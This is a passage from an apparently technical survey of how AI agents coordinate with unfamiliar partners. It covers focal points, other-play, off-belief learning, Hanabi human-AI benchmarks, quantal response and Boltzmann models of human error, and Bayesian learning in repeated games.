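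Schelling's informal results suggest that focal points help most when there are many options. When people in two groups of 22 tried to match a partner by naming heads or tails, 16 in one group and 15 in the other said heads. Pairs drawn at random from the two groups would match about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In another question, three players had to put the letters A, B and C in the same order. At least three quarters of the people in each role wrote ABC, and a random trio would agree at least 55% of the time, compared with 3% by chance.

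This solution assumes that the partner sees the same labels and finds the same one striking. That is often true of two people from the same culture. But an agent trained only on rewards has not learned that people usually put heads before tails, and two engineers may number the same actions differently. The payoffs don't contain this information, so an agent can get it only from people, either through data or from its designers.

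### Coordinating without labels

Other-play starts from the opposite assumption, that the players share no labels at all. It looks for the joint policy that maximizes

E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where φ is a relabelling drawn at random from those that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the 120 ways of permuting the five colours. A convention such as "a red hint means play your first card" fails under most permutations, so training removes it.

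Other-play assumes that its designers know the game's symmetries, which are hard to compute in general, and that the partner was also optimized to play with strangers. Hu and colleagues argue that if the partner uses other-play too, no other learning algorithm would do better.

Shuffling the colours removes only conventions that treat some colours differently. One of Hu and colleagues' other-play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention is as arbitrary as the ones other-play was meant to prevent, but shuffling doesn't remove it because it treats all colours alike.

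Treutlein and colleagues found a more basic gap. They defined the label-free coordination problem, in which each designer receives a randomly relabelled copy of the same game, runs an agreed algorithm on it, and enters the resulting agent to play with the others. They tested other-play on a two-round version of the two-plan game, where a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores −1. In the first round the players can only guess. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and either rule guarantees another match.

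Other-play rates repeating and switching equally, and separate training runs learned both rules. Two agents with the same rule earn 0.5 on average over the two rounds. An agent that repeats and one that switches earn −0.5, because whenever they match by chance in the first round, they mismatch in the second.

Treutlein and colleagues fixed this by adding a tie-break. Each designer trains up to 32 policies, scores them with a neural network randomly initialized from a seed that all the designers share, and enters the highest-scoring one. They proved that other-play with a suitable tie-break is optimal for the label-free problem, and in experiments it came close to the best possible score.

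They also consider this solution unsatisfactory, because a shared random seed is itself an arbitrary convention, the kind of thing they wanted to avoid. They would prefer designers to share only high-level ideas, not seeds or code, but concede that nobody has drawn a precise line between an idea and an implementation detail. They also suggest that a shared preference for simplicity could justify repeating a successful choice rather than switching. This would work much like a focal point, since it depends on both designers finding the same rule more natural.

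### Reasoning upwards from a random player

Level-k reasoning instead gives both players a common starting point. A level-0 player acts at random, a level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. In a variant called cognitive hierarchies, each level responds to a mixture of all the levels below it. A random player's hints in Hanabi carry no hidden meaning, so level 1 can rely only on a hint's literal meaning, and later levels build on that. The method assumes that the partner starts from the same point and reasons to a similar depth.

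Level-k reasoning doesn't solve the two-plan game, because both plans are equally good responses to a partner who chooses at random. Hu and colleagues saw the same weakness in their lever game after level-k reasoning failed in Hanabi. Over ten levels of Hanabi training, agents from separate runs never averaged more than 6.87 points together, and the score rose and fell from one level to the next.

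Much of that failure came from how they trained the levels. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained all levels at the same time instead of finishing one before starting the next. An agent that trains with a finished partner can learn to exploit that partner's quirks, which creates new private codes. A partner that is still changing has fewer stable quirks to exploit. Cui and colleagues also trained a final agent as a best response to the whole hierarchy, with most weight on the top two levels, so it was in effect trained with a population of partners derived from the theory. They report that it beat other-play and other recent methods when paired with a model that imitates human players.

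Level-k reasoning has another weakness, which is that level 1 expects its partner to go on playing at random and so never learns plans that need a competent partner. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, separated the two assumptions. Their agent interprets everything its partner has already done as if a random player had done it, but plans its next move as if both players will act well from then on. At each decision it uses

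π₁(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/T)

Here Q(a) is the expected reward of action a, assuming that a fixed policy π₀ (usually random play) produced the history so far and that both players follow π₁ afterwards. A higher T means more random play, unlike a higher τ.

Hu and colleagues proved that this gives exactly one policy for each π₀ and T if players take turns. The agent's beliefs about hidden information depend only on π₀, so the best last move doesn't depend on any convention. The best last move determines the best move before it, and so on back to the start. Two designers who run the algorithm separately should therefore get the same agent.

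A small game shows how off-belief learning differs from the other methods. Alice sees a pet, and Bob has to guess whether it is a cat or a dog. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Self-play agents learned to use the light as a code, and in cross-play half the pairs earned 10 points and the other half lost 10. The first-level agent in a cognitive hierarchy ended the game because it assumed that Bob acts at random and would waste any help. The off-belief agents removed the barrier and earned 5 points with every partner.

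In the two-plan game the players move simultaneously, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could then settle on either plan. They propose having the players move in turn while hiding the first move from the second player, which makes the policy unique again. But if π₀ is a coin toss, the second player believes that the first chose at random, so both plans look equally good and it tosses a coin too. The first player can then do no better than chance. Both designers get the same policy, but it still earns 0.5. A π₀ that favoured A would fix this, but the designers would have to agree on A beforehand.

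Hanabi suits the method better, because hints have a literal meaning to start from. Off-belief learning can also be repeated, with each level interpreting past actions as if the level below had taken them. Hu and colleagues tested it with three unfamiliar partners. Rank Bot signals mostly with rank hints and Colour Bot with colour hints, while Clone Bot is a behaviour-cloned copy of human players. These are the average scores out of 25:

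| Method | Cross-play | Rank Bot | Colour Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Level-k reasoning | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Other-play did well with Rank Bot because Rank Bot was itself one of the other-play agents. It scored only 4.05 with Colour Bot, so a high cross-play score can be a poor guide to how an agent will do with partners that follow a different convention. Off-belief learning was less one-sided, but it also became more committed to one convention at higher levels. Between levels 2 and 4, its score with Colour Bot rose by three points, while its score with Rank Bot fell by one and a half.

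None of these methods estimates which convention a particular partner follows. They choose a policy before play begins, and that policy works if the partner's conventions come from similar principles. An agent with memory may still adjust during the game, but the theory doesn't specify how.

### Including many conventions in training

If an agent with memory trains on the two-plan game with partners of whom half always play A and half always play B, it learns to watch the first round and match its partner from then on. Over ten rounds it earns 9.5 on average, compared with 5 for an agent that chooses at random each round. Population training needs no list of symmetries and no assumption that the partner reasons well, but the training partners must include some that follow the new partner's convention, or something close to it.

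That requirement is hard to meet when there are many conventions. In two-player Hanabi there are ten kinds of hint, one for each colour and each rank. A simple code could make each hint an instruction to play or discard one of the five cards in the partner's hand. Even if every hint must have a different meaning, there are about 3.6 million such codes, and real players also let the meaning depend on the situation. An agent could try to learn a partner's code one hint at a time, but hints are scarce and a wrong guess can lose the team a life.

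No person would use most of those codes, so in principle the pool could be much smaller. But random seeds don't favour the codes that people do use. When the other-play team tried population training, they built two groups of four agents each. The agents averaged about 23.5 within their group and 20 across groups. The two groups gave colour hints quite different meanings, and they scored well together mainly because they seldom used those hints. The team found both groups hard for a person to play with.

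### Taking the convention from people

By 2022, researchers had combined a rationality parameter with conventions learned from human games. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, first trained a behaviour-cloned policy on about 240,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. They then improved it with a search that looks ahead but stays close to human play, using a rule of the form

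P(a) ∝ h(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

where h(a) is the probability that the cloned player would choose action a, and Q(a) is the value the search gives it. If h is the same for every action, this is the logit rule with τ = 1/λ. The human data supply the convention and λ sets the skill, so the model avoids the mistake that Albatross makes in the two-plan game. If people play B 95% of the time, the rule with λ = 1 describes a player who chooses B 98% of the time, whereas a logit player with A as its reference would move towards A.

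Hu and colleagues used four settings of λ to represent people of different strengths, trained a best response to all of them, and added more search during play. They then recruited 56 people of varying skill, who each played one game with this agent, one with a plain best response to the cloned policy, and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

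| Players | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With the search agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

In the bottom row, experts did far better with each other than with either agent. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a few well-known sets of conventions that experts learn from forums and recognize in one another. Experts scored much lower with less experienced people, partly because those people played less well. But both agents did better with those people than the experts did, so the experts' skill was clearly not enough to cooperate well with them.

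The study was too small to show whether one agent scored better than the other. Even their lead over the human experts is only suggestive, because the standard errors in the top row are more than a point. In a second test, experts played repeated games with both agents and averaged 22.2 with the search agent and 21.2 with the plain best response (p = 0.097).

### The 2025 Hanabi challenge

Dizdarević and colleagues built the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge so that researchers could compare methods without recruiting people each time. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from another website, hanab.live, and used behaviour cloning to train imitations of the players. These clones were fragile, and in three-player games, teams of them lost all their lives about 71% of the time. They therefore trained the clones further by self-play, with a penalty for moving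 away from the cloned policy, and the failure rate fell to 0.3%.

The four finished proxies, two for each number of players, still give hints about as often as people do and have about as much information about the cards they play. The two-player proxies pick the same move as the human player 63% of the time, and the three-player ones 43% to 44%, slightly less often than the clones they came from. Dizdarević and colleagues did not test the proxies in games with people.

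Researchers can train on 3,079 of the games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three, but they don't get the proxies themselves. Each team registers its experiment in advance and plays 1,000 games with the proxies over the internet. These are the average scores of the main baselines:

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to behaviour cloning | 19.41 | 11.89 |
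| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the conventions described | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with only the game state | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Human proxies with each other | 22.76 | 20.86 |

No other team appears to have published a later entry. Off-belief learning came within two points of the proxies' own score without any human data. The best response used the open games, and Fictitious Co-Play used 144 checkpoints from 36 self-play runs. This result is the best evidence in Hanabi that a theory of how to interpret a partner can be more useful than a large pool of partners. The evidence covers only two-player games, because Dizdarević and colleagues had no trained three-player version.

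They conclude from the Fictitious Co-Play result that population methods may not coordinate robustly in complex games with hidden information. This goes further than the evidence, because they trained only one Fictitious Co-Play agent, with partners that differed only in their seeds and stage of training. They did not test any of the methods that deliberately make partners incompatible, which are designed to cover more conventions.

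DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had no training specific to Hanabi and played only 100 games. With two players, it lost all its lives in at least half of its games, even when given a written description of the conventions. With three players, it outscored every other baseline. Much stronger language models have appeared since, so these scores are weak evidence of what such models can do now.

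Albatross couldn't enter the challenge because each player in Hanabi sees only part of the game. The challenge also doesn't test whether an agent can tell conventions apart. All the recorded games follow the H-Group conventions, a large collection of techniques that players combine in their own ways, so the proxies all use broadly similar conventions. Off-belief learning does well with them, probably because those conventions, like its own, build on the literal meaning of hints. It wouldn't have this advantage if the convention were arbitrary, like which side of the road to drive on.

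Dizdarević and colleagues also trained a best response to clones made from the full dataset instead of the open games. It scored 22.59 with two players, almost as high as the proxies, and 18.80 with three. The comparison favours this best response, because the proxies come from the same recordings. Still, the result suggests that the best response trained on the open games fell short mainly because those games contain too little information about how these players use their hints.

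## Whether one rationality parameter describes real partners

Partners who share a convention still make mistakes, and Albatross has to predict its partner's. It assumes that people make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff, and that a single temperature τ sets the strength of this effect in every situation. The evidence that people make more damaging mistakes less often is much better than the evidence that one temperature fits every situation.

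### Evidence from laboratory games

Some of the best support comes from games in which the Nash equilibrium predicts that people will ignore a change in their own payoffs. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the first player's prize for matching on heads rises from 1 to 9. In the Nash equilibrium this player still chooses heads half the time, because any other rate would give the second player a reason to change. In experiments, people choose the option with the bigger prize more than half the time. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that this follows from any model in which players choose better options more often and choose an option more often when its payoff rises.

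In the traveller's dilemma, two people each name a sum of money. Both receive the lower sum, and whoever named it also gets a bonus at the other's expense. The Nash equilibrium is the lowest sum allowed, because each player gains by slightly undercutting the other. When the bonus is small, undercutting gains little, and almost all choices in the logit equilibrium can be near the top of the range. In one set of experiments, a single distribution of errors could explain how people's choices changed with the payoffs.

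### Whether evidence could refute the theory

In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that without restrictions on the errors, quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any single game. A good fit to one game without such restrictions is therefore not evidence for the theory.

In an example from Goeree and colleagues, a person chooses between an option worth 1 and an option worth 2, and misjudges the first by an amount that averages zero. With probability p the error is +2, so the worse option appears to be worth 3 and the person chooses it. Otherwise the error is −2p/(1 − p), and the person chooses the better option. Since p can be anything between 0 and 1, the theory can fit even a person who picks the worse option 99% of the time. Haile and colleagues showed that the theory is still this flexible if the errors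 for different actions must be independent, or if they must all have the same distribution.

The logit form requires both, so it rules out the trick. Goeree and colleagues also showed that much weaker conditions are enough to make the theory refutable. In the matching pennies game with a prize of 9, these conditions allow only a sixth of all possible combinations of behaviour.

Even the logit form is hard to refute in a single game with two actions. In the kitchen game, some τ fits any partner who serves at least half the time. Keeping τ fixed while changing the game is a harder test, and the results are mixed. Haile and colleagues list the traveller's dilemma as a success, but they also cite one study that formally rejected a fixed error distribution and another in which it predicted poorly across games. Other researchers found that the best-fitting value changed with the size of the payoffs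 or as players gained experience. Most studies had avoided the problem by estimating a new value for each version of a game.

Each state of an Overcooked kitchen is in effect a different small game, and Albatross uses one rationality parameter, τ, for all of them. It therefore has to assume that a partner's τ stays the same across games, which is the version of the theory that evidence can refute.

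Later tests have used each person's choices in several games. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) rejected the theory for its participants as a group, but failed to reject it for more than half of them individually. This is partly expected, because a mixture of logit players with different temperatures doesn't itself follow the logit rule. The result favours estimating τ separately for each partner, as Albatross does.

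Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, ran a similar experiment with matching pennies. Under the usual assumptions about payoffs and errors, they rejected quantal response for 70% of participants. When they let the data determine the shape of both, the figure fell to 30%. The logit form fit poorly because very large errors were more common than it predicts and moderate ones less common, which suggests that an agent using it would underestimate the risk of serious mistakes. People also tended to choose the option at the top of the screen, a bias unrelated to payoffs.

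### Wrong expectations instead of noisy choices

Quantal response equilibrium assumes that people predict each other correctly but choose imperfectly. Level-k models, which the Hanabi researchers used to train agents, began as descriptions of people and assume that they choose perfectly but predict others badly. Suppose each player picks a number up to 100, trying to guess half the average. Someone who expects the others to guess randomly (level 0) picks 25, and someone who expects the others to pick 25 picks 13. In experiments, many people choose numbers near these two. *Eye Movements in Strategic Choice* reports that researchers who fit such models typically find few people at level 0.

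In the kitchen game, a level-1 partner expects the agent to choose at random, so it thinks serving will help half the time, and it always serves. A level-2 partner expects a level-1 agent, which would work alone because it expects its partner to serve at random, and that isn't reliable enough. The level-2 partner therefore sees no difference between serving and idling, and serves half the time. It has reasoned further than the level-1 partner but is less reliable, and Albatross would estimate its τ as 0. If the agent relies on it, idling is the worst mistake it can make, but it doesn't know that idling does any harm.

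This example works only if the partner is certain of the agent's level, which cognitive hierarchies don't assume. A level-2 partner always serves, because serving is the better choice if there is any chance that the agent is at level 0 and will rely on the partner.

Researchers can also combine the two accounts by letting each level respond noisily to the one below. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer showed in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* that the cognitive hierarchy is a special case of a quantal response model in which players differ in skill and underestimate the skill of others.

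### The 2025 study of matrix games

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of these models in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. They collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in the United States across 2,416 two-player games with two actions per player. Each person was assigned 20 games, faced a new, anonymous opponent in each, and learned nothing about the results until the end. The study therefore measures how people play with strangers before they can learn anything about them.

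Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from the payoffs alone how often people chose each action. They scored each theory by its "completeness", where random guessing scores 0% and the network scores 100%. All scores are for games not used to fit the models. The figure for plain quantal response equilibrium is from the preprint, *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024).

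| Model | What varies from game to game | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Nothing | 22% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | Nothing | 76.5% |
| One step of reasoning, with noisy choice and risk aversion | Nothing | 82% |
| Two steps, with noisy choice, risk aversion and a separate noise level expected of others | Nothing | 86% |
| The same two-step model | Both noise levels | 96% |
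| A mixture of reasoning depths | Both noise levels and the mixture | 97% |

A model with a single rationality parameter, fitted once for everybody, achieved about three quarters of the network's improvement, which is a strong result for such a simple theory. Models of limited reasoning did not clearly outperform equilibrium models. In the preprint, quantal response equilibrium also reached 86% once it included risk aversion and a separate noise level for others.

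That separate noise level is a problem for Albatross, which assumes that a partner acts as if everyone shared the partner's temperature. In the preprint, dropping this assumption raised completeness by seven or eight percentage points. In one of the best-fitting models, the precision of people's own choices averaged 9.28, while the precision they seemed to expect of others averaged 1.09. So a skilled person may expect a stranger to make many mistakes. If the two players swapped roles in the kitchen game, such a person might sensibly work alone, and Albatross would count this as a mistake.

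Letting noise vary with the game produced the biggest gain. People chose less consistently when the two players' highest possible payoffs were more unequal, when payoffs varied more, and when finding a stable choice took more reasoning steps. They chose more consistently when one equilibrium gave both players their highest payoff. Zhu and colleagues combined such features into a complexity index and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new people. People took longer and felt less certain in the more complex games, although both correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.24).

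These results may overstate the problem for cooperative games. When all players share one reward, their highest payoffs are always equal, and the best outcome is an equilibrium that gives each player their highest payoff. The two features with the largest effects on noise therefore don't vary between these games. The other features still vary, and all of them together explained only a third of the variation in noise.

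The study also compared games rather than people, so it can't show how well a separate τ for each person would have done. Its participants could read every payoff from a table, whereas a cook in Overcooked has to work out the value of each move during play.

A single τ is most misleading when a partner faces easy and hard decisions in the same game. Suppose the partner in the kitchen game serves 99% of the time when the kitchen is calm and 55% when it is busy, and the two are equally common. An agent with one overall estimate expects 77% throughout and always relies on its partner, although it should work alone when the kitchen is busy. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes letting the rationality parameter depend on the state. That would solve this problem, but the agent would have more to estimate from the same few observations.

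### Consistent habits

A cook who always forgets the dishes is biased rather than noisy, and no value of τ describes this. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate the difference with a commuter who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter has taken route A four days in a row. The logit rule, which they call Boltzmann rationality, treats each day as a separate draw, so with a fixed temperature it still predicts B on the fifth day. Albatross would do a little better because it would lower its estimate of τ. But the logit rule never makes a worse option more likely than a better one, so Albatross could not give A a probability above 50%.

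Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential rule to whole policies instead of single decisions. If J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect, its probability is

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where β has the same role as τ. The person is assumed to have drawn one policy and to keep to it. Every observed action then changes the probability of each policy by Bayes' rule, so past choices help to predict future ones. The rule also needs a starting weight for each policy before reward counts. Laidlaw and Dragan chose weights that favour policies that nearly always do the same thing in the same state.

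The kitchen game makes the effect easy to calculate. Let s be the probability that the partner serves, and give each value of s the weight

exp(2s) × [s(1 − s)]^(−0.8)

The first factor favours useful partners, and the second, which uses Laidlaw and Dragan's setting, favours consistent ones. Before the first round, the agent puts the probability that the partner will idle at 20%. For the next round, that probability rises to 71% after the partner has idled once and to 93% after it has idled four times, well above the logit rule's limit of 50%.

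Overcooked has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes 1,000 random numbers along with the state, and each set of numbers produces a different policy. Training rewarded these policies for scoring well and for being varied. They then trained a second network on 50,000 simulated games to predict a player's next action from everything the player had done so far. None of this used human data, but it required knowing the reward.

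Laidlaw and Dragan tested the method on recorded games between people in three Overcooked layouts. It predicted the players' actions almost as well as behaviour cloning, while Boltzmann rationality did no better than random guessing. Boltzmann rationality's poor score is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the recorded actions were "stay", and a model can score well just by predicting that people will stand still. When they left those actions out, Boltzmann rationality improved, although it was still the worst of the three. They also used one fixed temperature for everyone, so they did not test fitting a temperature to each player, as Albatross does.

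Laidlaw and Dragan then trained agents to cooperate with each model of people and paired them with a human proxy. Agents trained with the policy distribution outscored those trained with Boltzmann rationality in all three layouts. But agents that could remember their partner's actions did about as well as agents that couldn't, which Laidlaw and Dragan suspect is because the agents with memory were harder to train. In these experiments, though, the gain came from practising with consistent partners, not from identifying the partner during play.

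The distribution gives little weight to habits that ruin the score, and Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that it may work poorly with someone who plays very badly. It is a good fit for a cook who takes a slightly longer path. But if a cook never fetches a dish in a kitchen where nobody else can reach the dishes, that habit would seem very unlikely at first, and the agent would need more evidence to recognize it.

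### What a wrong model costs

A wrong prediction lowers the reward only if it leads the agent to choose the wrong response. In the kitchen game, an agent that trusts its partner too little loses at most 0.4 per round, which happens when it works alone even though the partner always serves. An agent that trusts its partner too much loses at most 0.6 per round, which happens when it relies on a partner who never serves.

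The forgetful cook can cause the larger loss repeatedly. Suppose each job in a kitchen has the payoffs of the kitchen game, three jobs in four involve onions, and the rest involve dishes. The partner does every onion job and no dish job. If the penalty for missing any job is 1, the best-fitting temperature τ is ln 3, or about 1.1, which predicts that the partner will do any job 75% of the time. This is above the 60% needed to rely on the partner, so the agent relies on the partner for every job and earns nothing from the dish jobs. Watching for longer only makes the agent more certain that τ is 1.1.

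The agent averages 0.75 per job, but it would average 0.9 if it relied on the partner for onions and handled the dishes alone. Albatross's weaker score with the scripted partner who only loads the pot may be a real example of this shortfall.

### Wider models, warning signs and safe policies

One protection is a wider prior, which allows for more kinds of partner from the start. It could include a separate reliability for each job, a distribution over habits, or private preferences like those in Hidden-Utility Self-Play. The agent could then easily recognize the forgetful cook after a few missed dishes. However, it would also have more possibilities to rule out, and in a short game it may have to act before ruling out enough of them.

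An agent could also check whether any version of its model fits. Maximum likelihood doesn't check this, because it returns the best available τ however badly that value fits. Checking how probable the partner's actions were overall isn't enough either. The forgetful cook does 75% of its jobs, the same share as a partner with a temperature of 1.1 would do on average, so the overall probability looks normal.

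This cook's pattern of mistakes suggests that the logit model with one τ doesn't describe it well. The cook has missed four of 16 jobs, and all four were the dish jobs. If mistakes were equally likely on every job, the chance of that would be 1 in 1,820. An agent that searched for many different patterns would sometimes find one by luck, so it would need a strict threshold, but this pattern would pass most strict thresholds. The check works only because the logit model with one τ makes some patterns of mistakes very unlikely. It can't test a model that can fit any behaviour, like quantal response with unrestricted errors.

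Once the agent knows that its model is wrong, it can fall back on a policy that doesn't depend on the partner. In the kitchen game, working alone guarantees 0.6. But with the forgetful cook, keeping the wrong model earns more, 0.75, so the agent should stop relying on its partner only for the jobs where the model fails. Falling back doesn't help in some games, such as Forced Coordination, where an agent that gives up on its partner scores nothing.

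Albatross has a partial safeguard of this kind, because it works largely alone when its estimate of τ is low. The safeguard fails with the forgetful cook, whose good work with the onions keeps the estimate high.

### Populations can be wrong in the same way

A training population also builds in assumptions about people. If every partner who handles onions well also fetches dishes, an agent can learn that the two go together. The forgetful cook would then mislead the agent, just as he misleads Albatross. As with the tomato cook, adding more partners trained on the same reward won't help. Half-trained partners may not help either, because what a training algorithm learns last may have little to do with what people forget.

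A further difficulty, according to Laidlaw and Dragan, is that a population needs enough variety to include real people but not so much that the agent can't learn to cooperate with it. Their own method faces the same trade-off, since they describe the policy distribution as essentially an infinite population.

The two approaches do differ in how easily an agent can notice the problem. An explicit model gives a probability for each of the partner's possible actions, which the agent can compare with what the partner does. An ordinary population-trained agent outputs only its own next move. Its designers could keep the training partners and calculate how likely each would be to act as the new partner does, but that would add an explicit partner model to population training.

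## Partners who learn or have interests of their own

The forgetful cook keeps his habit however long the game lasts. Similarly, population training usually freezes the partners before the agent trains with them, and Albatross assumes that its partner keeps one temperature throughout a game. But people and many artificial agents adjust to whoever they are playing with.

In the two-plan game, an agent that copies its partner's last move does very well with a partner who always plays B, but with a partner who uses the same copying rule, it does well only if they match in the first round. Otherwise, each switches to the plan the other is leaving, and they mismatch in every later round. Under Boutilier's rule of choosing at random until the plans match, they would eventually coordinate, because sooner or later one would stay while the other switched.

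### Learning to predict another learner

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives the classic argument that two learners can come to predict each other. The players repeat a game endlessly. Each knows its own payoffs, starts with a belief about the other's strategy, updates that belief by Bayes' rule and always plays a best response to it. A strategy here is a rule for responding to any history, so it includes whatever learning the other player does.

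The theorem requires each player to give some weight, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. If both players meet this condition, they eventually predict future play accurately, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

A little weight is enough because a Bayesian player's errors can't keep adding up. Suppose a player gives the true strategy a prior weight w, and each prediction is scored by the logarithm of the probability the player gave to what happened. However many rounds are played, the player's total score is at most ln(1/w) below that of someone who knew the strategy. With a weight of 1%, the gap is at most about 4.6, so seriously wrong predictions must become rare.

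Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good cooperation, though, because players may not learn what would have happened if they had acted differently. In the kitchen game, an agent that works alone and a partner who idles can predict each other perfectly and stay at 0.6 forever. The guarantee also depends on the game having no end. Sandroni and Werlang's *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* showed that in long but finite games the same condition does not ensure play close to a Nash equilibrium.

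### Why a grain of truth is hard to supply

A player can consider many strategies possible and still fail to meet the condition. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) shows that this can happen even in a version of the two-plan game where a match earns 1 and a mismatch loses 1. Each player believes that the other always plays A, always plays B, or tosses a coin every round. Suppose one opens with A and the other with B. Each now expects the other to repeat its choice, so both switch, and they mismatch again. Each has then seen the other play both plans and concludes that it must be tossing a coin. Against a coin-tosser both plans are equally good, so neither player has a reason to switch again, and they can go on mismatching forever.

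The belief covered three strategies, but the other player used a fourth, which was to adapt after the first round. Adding adaptive strategies to the list doesn't solve the problem in general. To make good use of its predictions, a player tends to need a strategy more complicated than the ones it predicts, so its best response falls outside the list again. In Nachbar's 1997 version, players with suitably diverse beliefs each choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played.

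Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, put the conflict more generally. For a large class of games, no lists of possible strategies can meet three conditions at once:

- each player can learn to predict any strategy on its list for the other;
- each player has a best response that is on the other's list;
- the lists are broad enough, and similar enough, that they don't assume the players have already coordinated.

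The proof pairs every strategy with an "evil twin", a strategy for the other player. The original strategy would be a bad choice for a player who had learned to predict its twin. So if a player can learn to predict everything on its list of strategies the other player might use, and the twin is on that list, the original strategy can't be optimal.

A common belief about partners has this problem. Suppose each player thinks that the other chooses an action with some fixed but unknown probability, as the agent in the kitchen game did when it estimated how often its partner serves. With a standard kind of prior, these players carry out fictitious play, in which each best responds to how often the other has chosen each action so far. Neither then acts with a fixed probability, as the other assumes. Nachbar compares each player to someone "certain that he were more sophisticated than his opponent".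 Two Albatross agents would have the same problem, because each would assume that the other was playing its part in a logit equilibrium when both were playing responses to one.

Common interests weaken the objection. In the two-plan game, the evil twin of "always A" is "always B", which hurts the player using it as much as the partner. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) therefore requires only that players can learn to predict optimal play, not every strategy on the list. Under this weaker requirement, broad beliefs and rational learning are compatible in many coordination games. Norman shows that suitable beliefs exist, but not that every broad belief is suitable. The two players who mismatch forever don't have suitable beliefs.

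The difficulty is greater when interests conflict. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) gives an example in which two people play matching pennies every day for prizes such as an ice cream or a bag of chips, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. If A predicts that B will play tails, A plays tails. But if B is also good at predicting, B foresees this and plays heads, so A's prediction was wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them randomizes, and a perfectly rational player randomizes only when two actions are worth exactly the same. If tastes can take any value in a range, the chance of an exact tie is zero.

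Foster and Young proved that in games of this kind, with payoffs slightly perturbed at random, at least one player will almost certainly never learn to predict the other. This holds for every learning rule based on observed actions, however far ahead the players plan. The loop doesn't arise when both players share one reward, because a partner who foresees the agent's action wants to fit in with it. The proof also assumes that the players are perfectly rational. A logit player randomizes between actions even when one is slightly better, so there are probabilities for its partner to learn even when the payoffs aren't exactly tied.

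### The 2022 impossibility theorem

An agent could also do without beliefs about its partner and simply learn which of its own strategies earn the most. Loftin and Oliehoek asked whether this can work with a partner who adapts. Alice knows the payoffs of an endlessly repeated game but not Bob's strategy φ. V(π, φ) is her average payoff per round in the long run when she follows strategy π. She compares herself with a set E of simple strategies called experts, such as always taking the same action. Her adaptive regret is

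R(π, φ) = max V(e, φ) − V(π, φ), with the maximum over the experts e in E.

The first term is what Alice would have earned by following the best expert from the start, with Bob reacting to her doing so. The more common measure, external regret, treats Bob's past actions as fixed, so it leaves out any harm Alice did by changing his behaviour.

Their first example uses this game:

| | Bob plays b₁ | Bob plays b₂ | Bob plays b₃ |
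|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays a₁** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Alice plays a₂** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible Bob plays b₁ for as long as Alice plays a₁, but if she ever plays a₂ he switches to b₃ for good. Another plays b₂ for as long as she plays a₂, and switches to b₃ for good if she ever plays a₁. Game theorists call these grim-trigger strategies. Alice could earn 2 with either Bob if she knew which one she had, but she doesn't, and a wrong first move triggers the switch. The best she can guarantee is an average of 3/2, by tossing a coin once and keeping to the result, so her adaptive regret is 1/2. If the coin toss leads her to the wrong action, both of her actions earn 1 from then on, so her external regret shrinks to zero even though she earns only half of what she could have.

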